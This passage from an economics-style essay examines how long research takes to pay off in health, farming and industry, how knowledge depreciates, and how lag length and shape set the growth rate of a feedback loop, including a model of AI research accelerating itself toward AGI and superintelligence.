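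The choice of starting point can change the totals by years. Olanzapine's total is 20 years in the table, but 28 if it includes the research that preceded the drug itself. Hanney and colleagues could not find a consistent way to divide up this early research, although it seemed to contain more of the avoidable delays than other stages. They also warn against generalizing from seven cases, and some of their dates are estimates.

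Some stages take a long time for good reason. Doctors needed a large trial to learn whether screening for aneurysms did more good than harm, because screening finds some that would never have burst and the surgery to repair them is risky. Other delays occur because many promising treatments compete for the same grants and reviewers. Developers can save time by starting one stage before they finish another, but they lose more money if the earlier stage fails. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach for the COVID-19 vaccines.

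### Failed research and unfinished lags

Studies that trace successful treatments back to their origins leave out the ideas that failed. An earlier study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), instead followed ideas forward from publication. It started with 101 papers, published in major scientific journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the ideas had reached a randomized trial, and 19 had produced at least one favourable result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of those extensively. An average lag calculated from those five would leave out the other 96.

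Omitting failed research matters little for estimating how long a successful treatment takes, but much more for a government trying to predict what next year's research budget will produce. The farm estimates avoid this problem because they start from total research spending, which includes spending on failures. British estimates of the return on medical research also count spending on projects that led nowhere, but they take their lag from papers that guideline committees chose to cite.

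The share of published clinical studies that ever appeared in UpToDate ranged from 0.4 percent in pathology to 2.4 percent in neurology, so the lag of about a year applies only to a small minority of studies.

Recent discoveries also bias estimates of the lag, because only those adopted quickly have had time to reach patients. Suppose lags are spread evenly between 5 and 40 years, with an average of 22.5. If researchers in 2010 look at treatments discovered in 1990, they will find only those with lags of 20 years or less, and the average will be 12.5. Comparing these treatments with older ones would make medicine seem to be speeding up even though the lags had not changed.

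The 2003 forward-looking study has this limitation too. It followed each idea for about 19 to 23 years, less than the 24-year median that the same group later found by working backwards. Some of the 96 unlicensed ideas may have succeeded since. But those that had produced no human study within 10 to 12 years rarely produced one later, so many had probably failed for good.

Statisticians call such unfinished cases censored and do not have to discard them. An idea that has gone 20 years without reaching patients still provides evidence about the lag. Time-to-event methods, which medical researchers developed to study survival, combine finished and unfinished cases in one estimate.

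In *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) plan to use these methods on 159 articles about drugs for anaemia in kidney patients. They will measure the time from the day a trial's results first became public, including in a preprint or trial registry, to the first recommendation based on a systematic search of the evidence. Their sample comes from an existing guideline, so it excludes trials that guideline writers ignored. They acknowledge this limitation and intend the first study mainly as a test of the method.

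### Dates compared with weights

The lag of about 17 years in health research can't be compared directly with the 24 years that farm research takes to reach its peak effect, so the two numbers don't show that medicine is faster than farming. Health researchers measure the time to an event, such as a recommendation or the start of wide use, and most of the benefit comes after it. The farm lag distributions also include the decades of benefit after adoption.

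Suppose a treatment comes into use 17 years after the research, helps the same number of patients every year for 20 years, and is then replaced by a better one. A health researcher would record a lag of 17 years, but the benefits arrive an average of 27 years after the research. That happens to match the average lag in the preferred American farm model.

Economists who calculate the return on medical research use a single lag between spending and health gains. The cancer estimate compares health gains from 1991 to 2010 with research spending from 1976 to 1995, which puts all the weight in the knowledge stock on year 15. The estimated return is 10.1 percent a year. It rises to 14.6 percent with a 10-year lag and falls to 7.4 percent with a 20-year lag. These calculations vary the length of the lag but don't account for the spread of benefits over time.

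Toole's estimate is the health estimate most similar to the agricultural ones, because it statistically links past spending to a measured result, a company's application to sell a drug. Extending it into a full lag distribution for health would also require data on how quickly doctors adopt each drug, how much it helps patients, and how long it stays in use.

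## How fast research loses its effect, and the dispute over lag shape

Economists have studied how long research results keep their value mainly in industry, where they usually assume a lag distribution very different from the farm one. They count knowledge in the way they count machines. Each year's knowledge stock is last year's stock, less a fixed share for depreciation, plus new research spending:

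K(t) = (1 − d) · K(t−1) + R(t)

This is the perpetual inventory method, and d is the depreciation rate, traditionally 15 percent. A company that starts the year with a stock of $100 million and spends $20 million on research ends it with 0.85 × 100 + 20 = $105 million.

Applying the rule year after year gives research done k years ago a weight of (1 − d)ᵏ. At a depreciation rate of 15 percent, research has its full weight in the year a company does it, 85 percent of that weight a year later, 44 percent after five years and 20 percent after ten. Under this rule, research therefore has its largest effect immediately. Economists can add a gestation lag g by replacing R(t) with R(t−g), but few do. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) cites a review of 1,464 estimates of the return to industrial research. Of these, 97 percent used the perpetual inventory method,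 88 percent allowed no gestation lag, and 64 percent set depreciation at exactly 15 percent.

To count research as an investment rather than a running cost, national accounts need a depreciation rate. Fraumeni and Okubo (2005), in *R&D in the National Income and Product Accounts*, tried this for the United States with a rate of 11 percent and a one-year lag. According to *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall 2016), Britain's statistical office later chose 16 percent for all industries. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis allows no gestation lag, on the grounds that research adds to a firm's knowledge immediately. That may be reasonable for counting assets, but knowledge does not raise output while it is still in the laboratory.

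The table compares the 15 percent rule with two gamma curves for American farming. Alston and colleagues preferred the curve for state data (δ = 0.90, λ = 0.70) in 2010. The curve for national data (δ = 0.75, λ = 0.80) comes from later work by some of the same economists.

| Years since the research | 15 percent rule, share of total weight | Gamma, national data | Gamma, state data |
|---|---|---|---|
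| 0–9 | 80.3% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| 10–19 | 15.8% | 46.3% | 20.0% |
| 20–29 | 3.1% | 23.8% | 45.0% |
| 30–39 | 0.6% | 7.2% | 26.7% |
| 40 or more | 0.2% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Year of largest effect | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Average lag | 6 years | 17 years | 27 years |

If a government permanently raises research spending by a small amount, about 80 percent of the eventual productivity gain arrives within ten years under the 15 percent rule. The share is 21 percent under the national gamma curve and almost zero under the state curve.

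### Lost profit and lost knowledge

Part of the disagreement is about what depreciates. When a drug's patent expires, cheaper copies take much of the inventor's profit, but the drug still works as well and more patients may be able to afford it. The inventor's loss is private depreciation. Social depreciation occurs only when the knowledge becomes less useful to everyone, for instance because bacteria have become resistant to the drug. Fraumeni and Okubo note that the benefits of research can outlast a patent and can shift from the firm that did the work to other firms or to consumers.

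Li and Hall estimate private depreciation. They assume that firms choose their research budgets to make as much profit as possible. The expected profit from spending R on research in year t is

I(R) · Σ q(t+g+j) · (1 − d)ʲ / (1 + r)^(g+j)

where the sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here q is the firm's sales, r is its cost of capital, and I(R) is the profit per dollar of sales that the research brings in at first. I(R) rises with R, but by less and less. A firm should keep spending until the last dollar of research brings in just one dollar of expected profit. If firms expect the profit to fade quickly, they will spend less, other things being equal. Li and Hall can therefore work backwards from actual spending and sales to the depreciation rate.

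Li and Hall set the gestation lag at two years, largely because of a 2010 survey of 6,381 American firms. On average, the firms said that research took 1.94 years to begin contributing to profit. Drug companies reported the longest lag, at four years. Li and Hall also assumed that research earns 8.9 percent a year, the average return on all business assets.

Li and Hall used data from 1987 to 2007 for ten industries to estimate how fast research depreciates. Their rates ranged from 11.2 percent a year in pharmaceuticals to 73.3 percent in motor vehicles, with semiconductors at 22.6 percent, software at 30.8 percent and computers at 36.3 percent. At the software rate, the profit from research falls by half in just under two years once the gestation lag is over. They attribute the low rate in pharmaceuticals to strong patents and other barriers that keep competitors out.

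These rates are sensitive to how they are estimated. American carmakers earned negative returns during the period, and when Li and Hall assumed a return of 1 percent instead of 8.9 percent, the motor vehicle rate fell from 73.3 to 11.9 percent. A different statistical method gave 33.1 percent. A sensitivity check in the same paper, with the same stated assumptions as the main estimates, gives 27.7 percent for motor vehicles and 40 percent for software, which reverses their order. Earlier estimates vary just as widely. In 2005 Hall applied two methods to the same 16,750 firms. For drugs and medical instruments, one gave 15 percent and the other gave −11 percent, which would mean that research gains value with age.

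Even an accurate private depreciation rate can greatly overstate what society loses. Suppose a software company finds a faster way to search a database, and its rivals copy the method within two years. The company's extra profit disappears, so its research seems to have depreciated, but many more computers now search databases faster. Li and Hall say their model ignores such spillovers. They also cite a study by Li in which market leaders' research depreciated more slowly than their followers' in every high-tech industry. The rate therefore seems to reflect competitive position as well as the age of the technology. In an August 2016 draft, Li and Hall found lower rates for most industries as a whole than for the publicly traded firms in them, and suggested spillovers as a possible reason. For an AI feedback loop, the loss that matters is a result's declining usefulness to later researchers,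 which company profits do not measure.

### Maintenance research

Some knowledge loses its effect even without competition. For example, wheat bred to resist rust becomes vulnerable when the fungus evolves. Maintenance research, which replaces such varieties, is easy to overlook because nothing appears to change when it succeeds.

American corn yields grew by only 0.01 percent a year from 1866 to 1935, and wheat yields by 0.15 percent, according to the 2008 paper by Alston and colleagues. Innovation continued during these decades despite the slow growth. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that wheat growing had moved many miles north and west while pests and diseases evolved, so farmers needed a steady supply of new varieties to stop yields from falling. Valuing the research only by the rise in yields would therefore miss nearly all of its benefit.

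American farmers now replace their wheat varieties much faster than they did a century ago. Alston and Pardey report that varieties no more than three years old covered 1.3 percent of wheat land in 1919 and 10.5 percent in 2019. Old varieties may be failing sooner, breeders may be producing better ones more often, or both. Data on planted area cannot separate these explanations, although only the first means that more research goes into maintaining existing yields.

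Depreciation also means a constant research budget cannot raise productivity forever. At a rate of 15 percent, a knowledge stock of $100 million loses $15 million a year. If spending stays at $15 million, the stock stops growing, and so does the productivity that depends on it. Alston and Pardey point out that all research is then effectively maintenance research. The gamma curves lead to the same result, because the effect of each year's research eventually ends. In the growth equation used for AI, which has no depreciation, a fixed number of researchers keeps improving technology indefinitely.

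### Research with unending effects

Alston, Craig and Pardey (1998), in *Dynamics in the Creation and Depreciation of Knowledge, and the Returns to Research*, objected to the assumption that all research eventually loses its effect. They argued that knowledge does not wear out, although people stop using some of it. Few farmers still need a scythe, but the wheel, the electric light and the internal combustion engine remain in use. When a pest becomes resistant to a pesticide, the knowledge of how to make the pesticide is unchanged. If every result stopped contributing after 30 years, a country that stopped doing research would have no useful knowledge left 30 years later.

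Their model has two stages. Research spending over a limited number of past years produces this year's additions to knowledge, I(t). Those additions join a stock that fades slowly or not at all:

K(t) = (1 − d) · K(t−1) + I(t)

This resembles the industrial formula, but the additions depend on many years of earlier research instead of the current year's spending.

Economists cannot observe the knowledge stock directly, so Alston and colleagues eliminated it. They assumed that productivity, P, rises in a straight line with the stock, and subtracted (1 − d) times last year's productivity from this year's. Leaving out weather and random errors, the result is

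P(t) = constant + (1 − d) · P(t−1) + b · I(t)

where b is the effect of an addition to knowledge on productivity. Last year's productivity now stands in for all the older knowledge. If d is 0, knowledge lasts forever. If d is 1, only this year's additions count, which is what earlier studies implicitly assumed when they cut off the lag after a fixed number of years.

Alston and colleagues tested the model on American farm productivity from 1949 to 1991, using research spending back to 1890. When they allowed research lags of 30 years or less, they could reject a d of 1. But they could not estimate d precisely, and in one version anything from 0 to 30 percent a year was plausible. They also could not distinguish an unending effect from one that lasted about 50 years. This helps explain why some of the same economists later used 50-year gamma curves, which they regarded as a practical approximation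 to an infinite lag.

Their preferred models put the return to public farm research at 6.8 percent a year after inflation. Models that assumed shorter lags gave much higher estimates. In one set of models, the estimate was 22.5 percent when the lag was limited to 20 years, 8.1 percent at 30 years and 6.5 percent at 35 years.

Research budgets in neighbouring decades tend to be high or low together, so a model that leaves out spending from 40 years ago may credit the effects of that spending to more recent research. This truncation bias makes the recent research seem to produce larger and earlier benefits, which raises the calculated return. Assuming too short a gestation lag, the delay before research has any effect, can also raise the return. Alston and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which the estimated return fell from 79 to 15 percent a year under the assumption that research had no effect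 for the first five years.

The assumed shape of the lag also affects the estimated return. When Alston and colleagues imposed the trapezoid on the same American data, with lags of up to 33 years, they estimated a return of 47.8 percent. Their review of earlier studies found an average return of 78 percent for lags under 15 years, 62 percent for lags of 15 to 30 years, and 120 percent for longer ones. Seven estimates that used long trapezoids averaged 269 percent and account for much of the 120 percent average. Thirtle and colleagues likewise found that British returns depended on both the shape and the length of the lag.

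### A comparison on American farm data

*R&D lags in economic models* (Wang, Alston and Pardey, 2025) compares the main lag models using long-run data for American agriculture. Alston and Pardey give an early version of the results, covering eight models. Four use gamma curves, one uses the trapezoid, and two use the perpetual inventory method with depreciation of 10 and 15 percent. The eighth assumes that research has an immediate and permanent effect, as in the growth equation. This model follows a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who concluded that ideas were getting harder to find.

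For each model, the economists built a knowledge stock and estimated how productivity varied with the stock, the weather and a steady time trend. Because any two series that rise for decades will seem related, they also ran two tests. They used a trend test to check whether the knowledge stock drifted over time in the way the method requires, and a cointegration test to check whether productivity stayed near the level the model predicted.

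| Lag model | Change in productivity from 1% more knowledge | Sum of squared errors | Trend test | Cointegration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, peak at year 12 | 0.31% | 0.074 | Pass | Pass |
| Gamma, peak at year 24 | 0.24% | 0.098 | Fail | Pass |
| Trapezoid | 0.30% | 0.073 | Fail | Fail |
| Perpetual inventory, 10% | 0.23% | 0.077 | Pass | Fail |
| Perpetual inventory, 15% | 0.21% | 0.078 | Pass | Fail |
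| Immediate and permanent effect | −0.12% | 0.100 | Fail | – |

The model in which research has an immediate and permanent effect performs worst. It implies that more research lowers productivity. Its time trend alone rises by 2.3 percent a year, faster than farm productivity grew over roughly the same period, so the estimated effect of research has to be negative to offset the excess.

The evidence against the perpetual inventory method is weaker. With 15 percent depreciation, its squared error is only about 5 percent larger than that of the gamma curve with a peak at year 12. The method also fits better than the gamma curve with a peak at year 24, which did best on the state data. The trapezoid has the smallest error and is almost the same shape as the year-12 gamma curve, yet it fails both tests and the gamma curve passes both. Tests that separate two nearly identical curves can't provide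 strong evidence about the general shape of the lag. Alston and Pardey acknowledge that the statistics don't distinguish well between lag shapes, and say that prior knowledge of how farm research works is decisive.

In the journal version, Wang and colleagues reject the industrial and growth models on both statistical and prior grounds, and prefer a 50-year gamma curve. They estimate that a 1 percent larger knowledge stock raises farm productivity by 0.21 percent, and that an extra dollar of research brings $18 in benefits. In the 2023 working paper, *R&D Lags in Economic Models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey also preferred this curve but estimated 0.28 percent and $23. Both estimates fell by about a quarter in the journal version.

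In the early results, all the models except the one with an immediate and permanent effect implied similar returns. This is surprising because the return in the 1998 study was 6.8 percent in the preferred models and 47.8 percent with the trapezoid. One possible reason is that the 1998 equations had no time trend. Research had to account for all long-run productivity growth, so a poorly chosen lag could distort its estimated effect much more.

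### Is industry faster than farming?

In *Slow Magic* (2022; journal version 2023), Alston, Pardey and colleagues argue that research lags are long in industry too. They say that industrial studies and government figures for the knowledge stock leave out much of the time it takes to turn research into a product, as well as the years customers then take to adopt it. Griliches made a similar objection in 1992, writing that nearly simultaneous effects were "just not possible".

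Economists who use short lags for industry can reply that companies develop and replace products faster than farmers replace crops. The 2010 survey supports them, since only 1.35 percent of the firms reported a gestation lag of more than three years. An earlier study of 49 manufacturing firms found lags of 1.2 to 2.5 years. Company research also includes more applied work than public research does, which Griliches had earlier given as a reason to expect shorter lags. Farming also has causes of delay that are rare elsewhere. A plant breeder has to adapt each variety to local soils and climates and wait for crops to grow, whereas a software company can sell the same program almost everywhere.

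But the companies in the survey reported when research begins to contribute to profit, and the largest effect may come much later. The survey also covered only the companies' own research. Drug companies reported a gestation lag of four years, yet Toole found that 17 to 24 years passed between public funding of basic research and a company's application to sell a drug. Both figures can be right, because much company spending goes to drugs that are already well advanced.

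Surveys are even less reliable about how long research stays useful. British firms gave a median of six years, but when statisticians surveyed the firms twice, answers from the same person at the same company differed by an average of 3.9 years.

The evidence for long farm lags has better data on timing, because economists have dated the development and adoption of many crops and machines. It is less clear how far those dates apply to industry, because public crop research includes basic science and serves many small farms, while a manufacturer can use its own results in its own factories. In a 2020 study of the whole American economy, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers chose 6.5 years as a middle estimate of the delay before research produces benefits. That is more than three times the average in the company survey, but about half the time the faster gamma curve takes to peak.

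## How a lag changes the speed of a feedback loop

Published estimates of the average research lag range from a few years in industry to almost three decades in farming. A difference of that size changes how fast improvements in a feedback loop build on one another. Whatever the lag, whether improvements build up or fade away depends on the loop gain, G, which is the amount of later improvement that one unit of improvement causes in one pass through the loop.

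### The loop equation

Suppose a discovery puts technology slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed, and let a(t) be the size of this lead in percent. While the lead lasts, it helps researchers, and their extra work creates a further lead later. For example, a lead of 1 percent that lasts one year might bring a later lead of half a percent that lasts four years. Multiplying each lead by its duration gives one percent-year for the first and two for the second, so G is 2.

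Let w(s) be the share of this return that arrives s years later, so that all the shares add up to 1. These lag weights resemble those in the knowledge stock, but they cover the whole loop, including any wait before better technology reaches the researchers. Today's lead is the sum of the returns on all earlier leads:

a(t) = G · ∫ w(s) · a(t−s) ds

The integral covers every lag from zero upwards. Now suppose that the lead grows steadily at a rate γ, which has nothing to do with the gamma distribution. The lead s years ago was then a(t) · e^(−γs). Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by a(t) gives

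1 = G · ∫ w(s) · e^(−γs) ds

The factor e^(−γs) discounts late returns. A return that took 30 years to arrive comes from a time when the lead was smaller, so it adds less to today's lead than one that took five.

If γ is zero, there is no discount, and the integral is 1 because the weights add up to 1. The lead therefore stays constant only if G is exactly 1. If G is above 1, the growth rate must be positive to bring the right-hand side back down to 1, and if G is below 1, the lead must shrink. The lag weights affect how fast the lead grows or shrinks, but not this threshold.

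The rate γ is the growth rate of the lead, not of technology as a whole. If γ is 10 percent a year, a lead of 1 percent becomes a lead of about 1.1 percent a year later, however fast technology was already improving. The equation holds only while the lead is small and the gain and lags stay the same.

### Populations and epidemics

Demographers use the same equation for population growth. Leonhard Euler derived a special case in 1760, and Alfred Lotka published a general version in 1911. Here, G is the average number of daughters a woman has, and the lag is her age when she has them. If every woman has two daughters, the population grows by 3.5 percent a year if the births come at age 20 and by 1.7 percent a year if they come at age 40.

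In epidemiology, the gain is the reproductive number, the average number of people one patient infects. The lag is the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Epidemiologists had several formulas relating the reproductive number to an epidemic's growth rate, and they gave different answers. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) showed that all of them are versions of Lotka's equation with different lag distributions.

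A feedback loop with a higher gain can grow more slowly if its lag is longer, as two of their examples show. Each hepatitis C patient infected between 2.9 and 6.8 others, depending on the shape of the lag, but the generation interval was around 20 years and the epidemic grew by about 9.6 percent a year. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, each patient infected fewer than 1.8 others, but the generation interval was under three days and cases grew by 20 percent a day.

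The equation assumes constant conditions, so epidemiologists usually apply it over short periods, before immunity and behaviour change much. *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* states this assumption explicitly for variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The assumption is much stronger for a research loop with a lag of decades, because the gain would have to stay the same for several passes before the lead settled into steady growth.

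### Growth with a fixed lag

The simplest case is a loop in which every return takes exactly T years. The equation becomes 1 = G · e^(−γT), and its solution is

γ = ln(G) / T

With a gain of 2, a lag of 28 years makes the lead grow by 2.5 percent a year. That lag is roughly the average in the farm research curve that Alston and colleagues preferred for state data. A lag of 17 years, the best-known figure for health research, gives 4.1 percent, and a lag of six months, which might suit an AI company, gives 139 percent. These rates compound continuously, so a lead growing at 139 percent a year doubles every six months and quadruples in a year.

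A loop's growth rate is inversely proportional to its lag, so halving every wait in the loop doubles the growth rate. This is true for any shape of lag as long as the gain does not change. The gain has a weaker effect because growth depends only on its logarithm. With a fixed lag, raising the gain from 2 to 4 speeds up growth as much as halving the lag.

The growth rate describes a loop after several passes, so it can mislead about the early years. With a fixed 28-year lag, a discovery made in 2026 produces no return until 2054. Under the farm curve, with a gain of 2, a 1 percent lead lasting one year would return only a hundredth of a percent-year in the first ten years. Knowing that this loop eventually grows by 2.5 percent a year would therefore help little in forecasting the next decade.

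### Why the shape of the lag matters

Research pays off over many years, some of it early and some late. For a gamma distribution with an average of T years and a shape parameter k, the growth rate is

γ = (k/T) · (G^(1/k) − 1)

A high k concentrates the returns around the average lag. When k = 1, the lag is exponential, so returns are largest at first and then fade at a constant rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate reproductive numbers. The gamma shape is a reasonable approximation for Ebola, measles and rabies, according to *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*.

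A gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 10 and a mean of 28 years closely resembles the farm curve for state data. The table shows how much the lead grows each year under this distribution, a fixed lag and an exponential lag, all with the same mean.

| Loop gain | Fixed lag | Gamma, shape 10 | Exponential lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.34% | 0.34% | 0.36% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 8.2% | 9.2% | 32% |

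For a given gain and average lag, a fixed lag always produces the slowest growth. Wallinga and Lipsitch explain why using an epidemic in which half of all infections happen a little earlier than average and half a little later. The early infections cause further infections sooner, which more than makes up for the delay from the late ones.

The same happens in a research loop if half of the return arrives after 14 years and half after 42. The average lag is still 28 years, but the lead grows by 2.7 percent a year instead of 2.5 with a gain of 2, and by 11.8 percent instead of 8.2 with a gain of 10. With a gain of 2, the early returns account for 68 percent of today's lead. With a gain of 10, they account for 96 percent, because the lead was so small 42 years ago that research from that time adds little to today's lead. Removing the late returns would lower growth in this case only from 11.8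 to 11.5 percent.

Near the threshold, the discount is so small that early and late returns count almost equally, so the three shapes in the table give nearly the same growth at a gain of 1.1. A forecaster needs to know little more than the average lag when the loop is weak, but the average can be very misleading when the loop is strong.

Even a small share of quick returns can greatly speed up a strong loop. If a loop has a gain of 10 and a fixed lag of 28 years, it grows 8 percent a year. If a tenth of the return arrives after one year instead, growth rises to 15 percent. If a fifth does, growth rises to 69 percent, because the quick returns now have a gain of 2 and would double the lead every year on their own. In general, a loop grows at least as fast as any part of it would grow alone. This matters for AI research because better software brings returns much sooner than better chips.

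The dispute over lag shapes in economics therefore matters a lot for how fast a loop grows. With a gain of 2, a loop grows about 2.6 percent a year under the gamma curve for state farm data, about 4.5 percent under the gamma curve for national data, and about 17 percent under the industrial rule of 15 percent depreciation. Most of the difference comes from the average lag, and the rest from the shape of the curve.

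The early weights largely determine the speed of a strong loop. They are also among the hardest to measure, as Baldos and colleagues found for American farming.

### Burtsev's model of AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies this kind of analysis to AI. The model measures capability, x, by how cheaply AI systems can complete a fixed set of tasks to a given standard. It uses a logarithmic scale, so equal steps in x are equal percentage cuts in cost. Capability improves according to

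dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^(Φ(x(t−τ)))

Here r is the basic productivity of research, and f(x) falls as the remaining problems get harder. The last factor, the help AI gives to research, depends on capability τ years ago because an improvement has to go through testing, training and deployment before researchers can use it.

For small leads, two numbers describe the loop. The first, g, measures how strongly an earlier gain in capability speeds up today's research. Burtsev divides it into the help that AI could give in principle and the fraction of that help that survives the development process. If an AI system proposes twice as many experiments as a company can run, for example, part of the help goes to waste. The second number, σ, measures how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If v is the current speed of progress, a small lead ξ changes according to

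dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vg · ξ(t−τ)

The first term shrinks the lead, because a company that is ahead has already solved the easier problems, which are still unsolved on the path it is compared with. The second term is the return from the loop. Each unit of lead lasts 1/(vσ) years on average and creates vg units of new lead per year. The product of these, g/σ, is the loop gain, which Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number.

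If the lead grows at a steady rate γ, the equation becomes γ + vσ = vg · e^(−γτ). We can rearrange this as

1 = (g/σ) · e^(−γτ) · 1/(1 + γ/(vσ))

The second factor is the discount for a fixed lag of τ years, and the third is the discount for an exponential lag that averages 1/(vσ) years. When one lag follows another, their discounts multiply, so Burtsev's model is the loop equation for a fixed lag followed by an exponential lag.

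The speed of progress, v, cancels out of the gain. More researchers or more computing power can make progress faster without bringing the loop closer to the threshold, because they speed up a lead's returns and its erosion equally. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that a loop is amplifying itself. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress, since its growth rate rises smoothly from zero.

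More research makes a loop that is already above the threshold grow faster, but only up to a limit. As v rises, the exponential lag shrinks towards zero while the fixed delay stays the same, so the growth rate approaches ln(g/σ)/τ, the formula for a fixed lag. The table shows this for a gain of 2.

| Average time a lead lasts | Growth per year with no delay | Growth per year with a six-month delay |
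|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 9% |
| 1 year | 100% | 53% |
| 0.1 years | 1,000% | 117% |
| 0.01 years | 10,000% | 136% |

The delay hardly matters in the first row. In the last row, progress is a thousand times faster, but the lead's growth rate rises only about 15-fold, to close to the limit of 139 percent. Only a shorter delay or a higher gain could raise that limit.

The limit also applies when the lead is no longer small. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* adds a fixed deployment delay to the standard growth equation, in which the gain equals the return to research, λ/β. If the return is above 1, the logarithm of technology eventually grows exponentially at a rate of ln(λ/β) divided by the delay. With the return of 1.386 from Chan and colleagues and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Technology that had improved tenfold would reach a hundredfold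 improvement about six months later and a ten-thousandfold improvement about six months after that. Technology still never becomes infinite at a finite date, and Ord also finds that a fixed delay rules out a singularity.

Cunningham and colleagues get the same threshold by adding two effects of better algorithms on the pace of research. The first is that better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is, and the second is that they make AI more capable, which speeds up research. They calculate the second effect by multiplying the percentage responses at each step. Suppose that 1 percent better algorithms make AI 0.5 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capable AI speeds up research by 0.8 percent. The second effect is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the first is 0.5, the total is 0.9, just short of the 1 that self-sustaining acceleration requires. In Burtsev's terms, g is 0.4 and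 σ is 1 − 0.5, so the gain is 0.8. The total and the gain differ in size, but they are always on the same side of 1.

### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev uses the model to compare how long AI might take to reach two thresholds, one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, and one for superintelligence. Burtsev set the time to AGI without feedback at 24 years to match expert surveys with typical dates around 2050. The delay is always six months, and only the strength of the feedback changes. The peak gains in the table follow from Burtsev's formula for the gain.

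| Scenario | Peak loop gain | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The times are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev says that no direct evidence yet constrains how strong the feedback is, how quickly research gets harder, or how the usable share of AI's help grows. Burtsev also chose where the two thresholds sit on the capability scale. The model assumes a limit to what the current research approach can achieve, so the gain always falls below 1 as capability nears that limit. A new approach could move the limit and start another period of amplification.

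In the scenarios, a feedback loop can greatly speed up AI progress even if it amplifies itself only briefly or not at all. In the smooth scaling scenario, the gain never exceeds 0.2, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the weak scenario, the gain rises above 1 only briefly, but feedback still cuts the time to AGI by almost half.

The six-month delay has very different effects at the two ends of the table. At the start of the scenarios, if feedback has not yet raised the pace of research, a lead lasts 12 years on average, so another six months makes little difference. In the rapid scenario, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less time than the delay itself, so all the AI help researchers use during this step comes from systems that had not yet reached AGI. A longer delay would mean researchers were using even older systems when progress is fastest.

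Improvements also spread between organizations, which gives a loop more than one path. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.5 units at the other. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but together they have a gain of 1.2, so improvements at both companies grow.

In another of Burtsev's scenarios, three groups that share their advances widely go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three closed laboratories. The open groups have a longer delay (six months, compared with about three and a half months) and put less effort into research, but their stronger sharing outweighs both disadvantages. Burtsev chose all of these values for illustration.

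### How depreciation can stop a loop

A gestation lag postpones the return from research, while depreciation reduces the total return. Suppose that a lead of 1 percent lasting one year eventually creates a new lead of 0.2 percent, which then shrinks by 10 percent a year. The new lead lasts ten years on average, so the gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it shrank by 25 percent a year, it would last only four years on average, and the loop would fade out because the gain would be 0.8, which is below 1.

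With depreciation still at 10 percent, the lead grows by 10 percent a year if there is no gestation lag, 3.7 percent if the lag is 10 years, and 1.2 percent if it is 50 years. As the lag lengthens, the growth rate approaches zero but never reaches it, because the total return is still twice the original lead.

This changes if research loses value during the lag. If the 10 percent loss begins as soon as researchers finish their work, a ten-year gestation lag leaves only 37 percent of the effect. The gain falls from 2 to 0.74, and the loop stops. With these numbers, the loop can continue only if the lag is shorter than about 6.9 years. The demographic version of the equation includes the same kind of loss. Wallinga and Lipsitch multiply the chance that a woman survives to each age by the number of daughters she has at that age, so a girl who dies young adds nothing to the next generation. An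 AI company faces a similar loss if it tunes a training method for one model and the next model has a different design.

Depreciation leaves the gain unchanged, at λ/β in the standard growth equation, if all technology loses the same percentage each year. The path with the lead and the path without it then fall by the same proportion, so a 1 percent lead stays at 1 percent. But technology still declines if research adds less each year than depreciation removes, even when the gain is above 1. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether depreciation affects new results in particular or the whole stock of technology.

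### An illustration from farming

Farm research normally has only a weak feedback loop. Suppose it had a stronger one, in which research effort rose by 1 percent whenever farm productivity rose by 1 percent. This might happen if governments always spent the same share of farm output on research. The loop gain would then equal the percentage increase in farm productivity from a 1 percent larger knowledge stock, which is 0.28 in the working paper by Wang and colleagues. This figure already accounts for the depreciation of past farm research, so we don't need to subtract it again.

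At a gain of 0.28, the loop fades out. A lasting 1 percent rise in productivity from an outside cause would eventually bring another 0.28 percent, then 0.08 percent, then 0.02 percent. The total is 1/(1 − 0.28), or about 1.4 percent. If the average lag is 17 years, as in the gamma curve for national data, the extra 0.4 percent arrives an average of 24 years after the original rise. A shorter lag would bring it sooner but would not make it larger.

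The result also holds with higher estimates. The estimate of 0.21 in the journal version by Wang and colleagues would multiply the original gain by about 1.3, and the estimate of 0.56 that Alston and colleagues found with state data would multiply it by about 2.3. With a return of 0.28, the loop would reach the threshold only if research effort rose by about 3.6 percent for every 1 percent rise in productivity.

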